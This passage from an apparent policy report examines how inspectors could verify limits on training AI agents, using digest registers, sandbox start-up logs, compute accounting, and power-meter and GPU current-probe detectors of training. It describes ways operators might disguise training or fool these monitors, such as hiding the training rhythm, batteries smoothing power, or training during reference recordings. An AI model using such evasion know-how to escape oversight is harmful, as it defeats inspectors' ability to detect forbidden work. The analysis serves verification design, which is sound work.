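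|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Temporary access, in some versions | Registry of chip activity | Visits and cameras | Interviews, whistleblowers | Implied by re-running work |
| Harack and colleagues | Programs check it in a neutral data centre | Commitments about computations or network traffic | Inspection, then monitoring | A supporting role | Implied by "all code" |
| Mittelsteadt | Only in verification zones | Fingerprints of approved code | None; inspectors examine the machine | No role | Outside its subject |

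### Showing that something is absent

Harack and colleagues point out that it is much easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. A country can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but would need a great deal of evidence to prove that it lacks one. Even if it gave a convincing account of one team's work, it might still be unable to show that no other team existed.

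Under a tool-only rule, a company could open an image and show that the image only checks short programs. But it couldn't show that it had no other images, however many it opened. This is a problem for inspectors and also for honest companies, which may have no way to clear themselves.

According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors can use three methods. They start with what a country has declared, because a declaration makes a limited number of concrete claims that they can test. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also check how much computing power the declared work accounts for, because computing power is finite and the rest is all that is left for undeclared work. This last method depends on knowing the total, so secret chip production would undermine it.

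### A check that joins files to other records

The check below combines ideas from these schemes with records that some developers already keep. It is not a published or tested procedure. It relies little on names and labels, because a developer can remove them with almost no effort.

1. **Fix the digests in advance.** Before the period under inspection, the developer gives the inspector a register with the digest of every image, workspace, toolkit and mounted program that it plans to use in sandboxes. The developer adds new items with a date. If the platform converts images or merges their layers, as DeepSeek's does, the register needs the digests from after the conversion.
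2. **Match them to start-up records.** The inspector obtains the gateway's or cluster's record of every sandbox that started, and looks for digests that aren't in the register. The same records would show repeated starts from one image, which are a sign of training.
3. **Start a random sample and probe it.** The inspector picks start-up records at random and has those sandboxes started again with the same settings. The inspector's own program then lists the tools inside and tries to reach the internet, both directly and through every service the sandbox can contact. The inspector should also probe some sandboxes that are already running.
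4. **Compare the sample with its transcripts.** The inspector lists every tool the model used and checks that each one was in the image or in a declared mount.
5. **Account for processors and storage.** The inspector adds up what the declared work should have used and compares the total with what the machines actually used.

| Problem | Step that should catch it | When that step would fail |
|---|---|---|
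| An image that the developer left out of the register | 2 | The start-up records are incomplete too, in which case step 5 might show a gap |
| A false network label | 3 | Someone has fixed the platform since the original run, so the restarted sandbox behaves differently |
| A tool mounted as the sandbox started | 2, if the records include mounts | The records contain only the image |
| A tool added later | 4, or a probe of a running sandbox in step 3 | The model never used the tool, and no probe ran at the right time |

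The main advantage of joining records from several systems is that someone who falsified the register would also have to keep the start-up records, transcripts and machine use consistent with it. Honest developers will have mismatches too, because people forget to register images and logs lose entries. The inspector would need to ask for an explanation before treating a mismatch as a violation.

Step 5 is the weakest step for sandboxes because they need so little processor time and storage. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 processor cores and the inspector can explain 97% of their time over a month. The other 3% is 216,000 core-hours. If each sandbox reserves two cores for 17 minutes, that is enough for about 380,000 sandboxes, or more than 60 training runs of the average size in Amazon's campaign A. Similarly, 1% of DeepSeek's 130 TB of storage could hold almost 100 copies of the compressed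 SWE-smith environments from SWE-MiniSandbox.

The accounts for AI chips are more useful, since the model and the learner both need such chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. They provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 operations would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or just under 1% of the total. An inspector who could explain more than 99% of the chips' time could rule out a run that size that month. To rule out a run at the lower limit of 10^22 operations, the inspector would have to explain more than 99.99%, which seems unrealistic.

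Whether that matters depends on the rule's purpose. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, verification could be good enough even if an inspector missed a small agent-training run. No accounting of this kind could meet the standard set by a ban on all agent training.

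### Power meters and current probes

Registers, logs and transcripts all come from the developer. An inspector could instead measure the chips' electricity use with a meter the developer doesn't control.

When many chips train a model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole site. They adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track the rhythm, which drifts as chips heat up or slow down.

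The method was tested on simulated five-minute recordings of a site running either a large training job or ordinary inference (the use of a finished model), with smaller training jobs in the background in both cases. It detected at least 96% of the large training jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% after moderate drift. A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

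At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 of these periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

They then simulated eight ways an operator might disguise training. Most hardly worked. The most effective disguise hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In an experiment with a small language model, this disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a leading model.

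The main weakness of this evidence is that all the power data was simulated. The researchers based the training part on published measurements, but they had to construct the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against a real site. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and a data centre might install one just to protect the power grid.

Measurements closer to the chips are more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on a GPU's power supply and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the step that changes the weights. When they disguised training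 in four ways, an improved detector caught at least 99% of it under three of them.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that an operator had declared and used a detector to flag everything else, rather than teaching it what training looks like. The declared work on his single GPU was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training he inserted into ordinary inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

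It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU was idle for almost all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip could be much higher. The model also had only 168 million parameters.

The detector depends on accurate recordings of declared work. If they leave out a permitted task, the alarm will usually sound whenever the chip does that task, and the inspector will notice. But if the chip was training during the recordings, the detector may treat training as normal and give no warning. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and occasionally test the monitor with work they know to be training. Several sessions are needed because, in one of his checks, a reference from one recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

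### Would the meters notice agents learning?

None of these three studies tested reinforcement learning, so the answer has to be inferred. In agentic reinforcement learning, much of the computation is running the model to choose its next action. In most of Amazon's training runs, only half of the GPUs were assigned to the learner. The other half would probably produce meter readings like those of GPUs serving customers, because generating text is the same operation in both cases.

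The learner is a better target because it has to update the weights, which Gargiulo and Kulp found the easiest part of training to recognise. A probe on each of the learner's chips would probably detect the updates. A meter for the whole site might not, because the learner may wait many minutes for a batch of attempts to finish. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the method worked even when training used only a fifth of the AI equipment's power, but the training ran throughout the recording.

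An alarm at a site that runs agents would also be ambiguous. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation can have a rhythm like training's, and evaluation is the main innocent explanation for agent sandboxes. Suppose an inspector has found such sandboxes and thinks training and evaluation equally likely. If the alarm sounds for 96% of training runs and 1% of evaluations, hearing it raises the probability of training from 50% to 99%. If it sounds for half of evaluations, the probability rises only to about 66%. Nobody has measured how often it would sound for evaluations of agents.

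A meter can't show what a model is learning. A rule limited to tool use would still allow a company to train a model that writes single answers, and those updates would presumably look much like an agent's. Kimpson's detector also flagged a run that calculated updates and then discarded them, so an alarm doesn't prove that any weights changed. The meter is therefore most useful on chips where the developer has declared no training. On other chips, the inspector needs the sandbox files to show that agents are involved and the meter to help show that training is happening.

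The combined evidence would be stronger if the times matched. Suppose a burst of sandboxes finished, the learner's chips then showed an update, and another burst began shortly afterwards. If this happened hundreds of times, evaluation would be a poor explanation for the pattern.

Network traffic might be a simpler clue. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that text can get out but the much larger exchanges needed for training can't. This would also hinder agent training, because the trainer has to keep sending new weights to the servers that run the model. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 GB, whereas 10,000 words of text take up less than a tenth of a megabyte. A server for customers doesn't need to load new weights every few minutes, so frequent transfers of that size could suggest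 training. They would be harder to detect if the trainer sent only a small set of changes each time.

### Objections, and the replies to them

Developers would object first that inspections could expose their secrets. Harack and colleagues regard the tension between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. They note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because inspectors might have learned civilian companies' trade secrets. Training environments are also valuable as trade secrets. DeepSeek's imitation business software, for example, might reveal the company's own methods and how its partners work.

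To protect developers' secrets, Mittelsteadt would limit what inspectors can open, while Harack and colleagues would have a program examine the data in a neutral data centre and report only whether the developer had followed the rules. For sandbox files, a developer could first hand over digests, which reveal nothing about an image unless it matches one the inspector already has. The developer would then open only the images the inspector picked at random. This seems a reasonable compromise, though the inspector would still see some secrets.

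An inspector's access could also help a thief or a foreign government. Some images contain passwords and keys, and a log of network rules would help an attacker find a company's weak points. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using secure areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart caution that current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think new equipment outside the chips could be ready much sooner than new chips, perhaps after several months of focused work.

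Inspectors may also lack the skill to understand what they see. Mittelsteadt considers this a basic obstacle, since even good engineers can't decipher some of the software that machine learning produces. The objection is weaker for sandbox files than for a model's weights, because build instructions and network rules are short texts that many software engineers can read. It is harder to know how a particular platform applies them, as Amazon's ineffective labels showed, so an inspector would need help from the company's staff or enough time to run tests.

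The number of sandboxes is harder to deal with. DeepSeek starts millions a day, and the investigators from METR and Redwood needed AI models to get through little more than a thousand transcripts. Harack and colleagues argue that random checks of small jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt to get around the rules, because it would involve many jobs. These checks would rarely find a single small run, though.

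MIRI suggests that AI could classify computing work without exposing sensitive data. An inspector could use the same approach to sort container images and transcripts, then check a random sample by hand to estimate how often the AI was wrong. Automated checks could also handle routine cases and pass only unclear ones to people, an option Harack and colleagues raise.

### What outsiders can see now

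On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed on dates on 3 December. A Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

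These auditors will monitor the safety of models, which is a different job from the inspector's. The deadlines don't specify which files or logs they may see. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. As part of the plan, the companies promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who took that promise seriously would have good reason to ask for network settings and test some sandboxes.

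In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies, require risk assessments and outside tests, and let the government block risky training. If the law gave these evaluators access to training systems as well as finished models, they could probe sandboxes while a model was still working in them, which auditors who arrive after a run has ended could not do.
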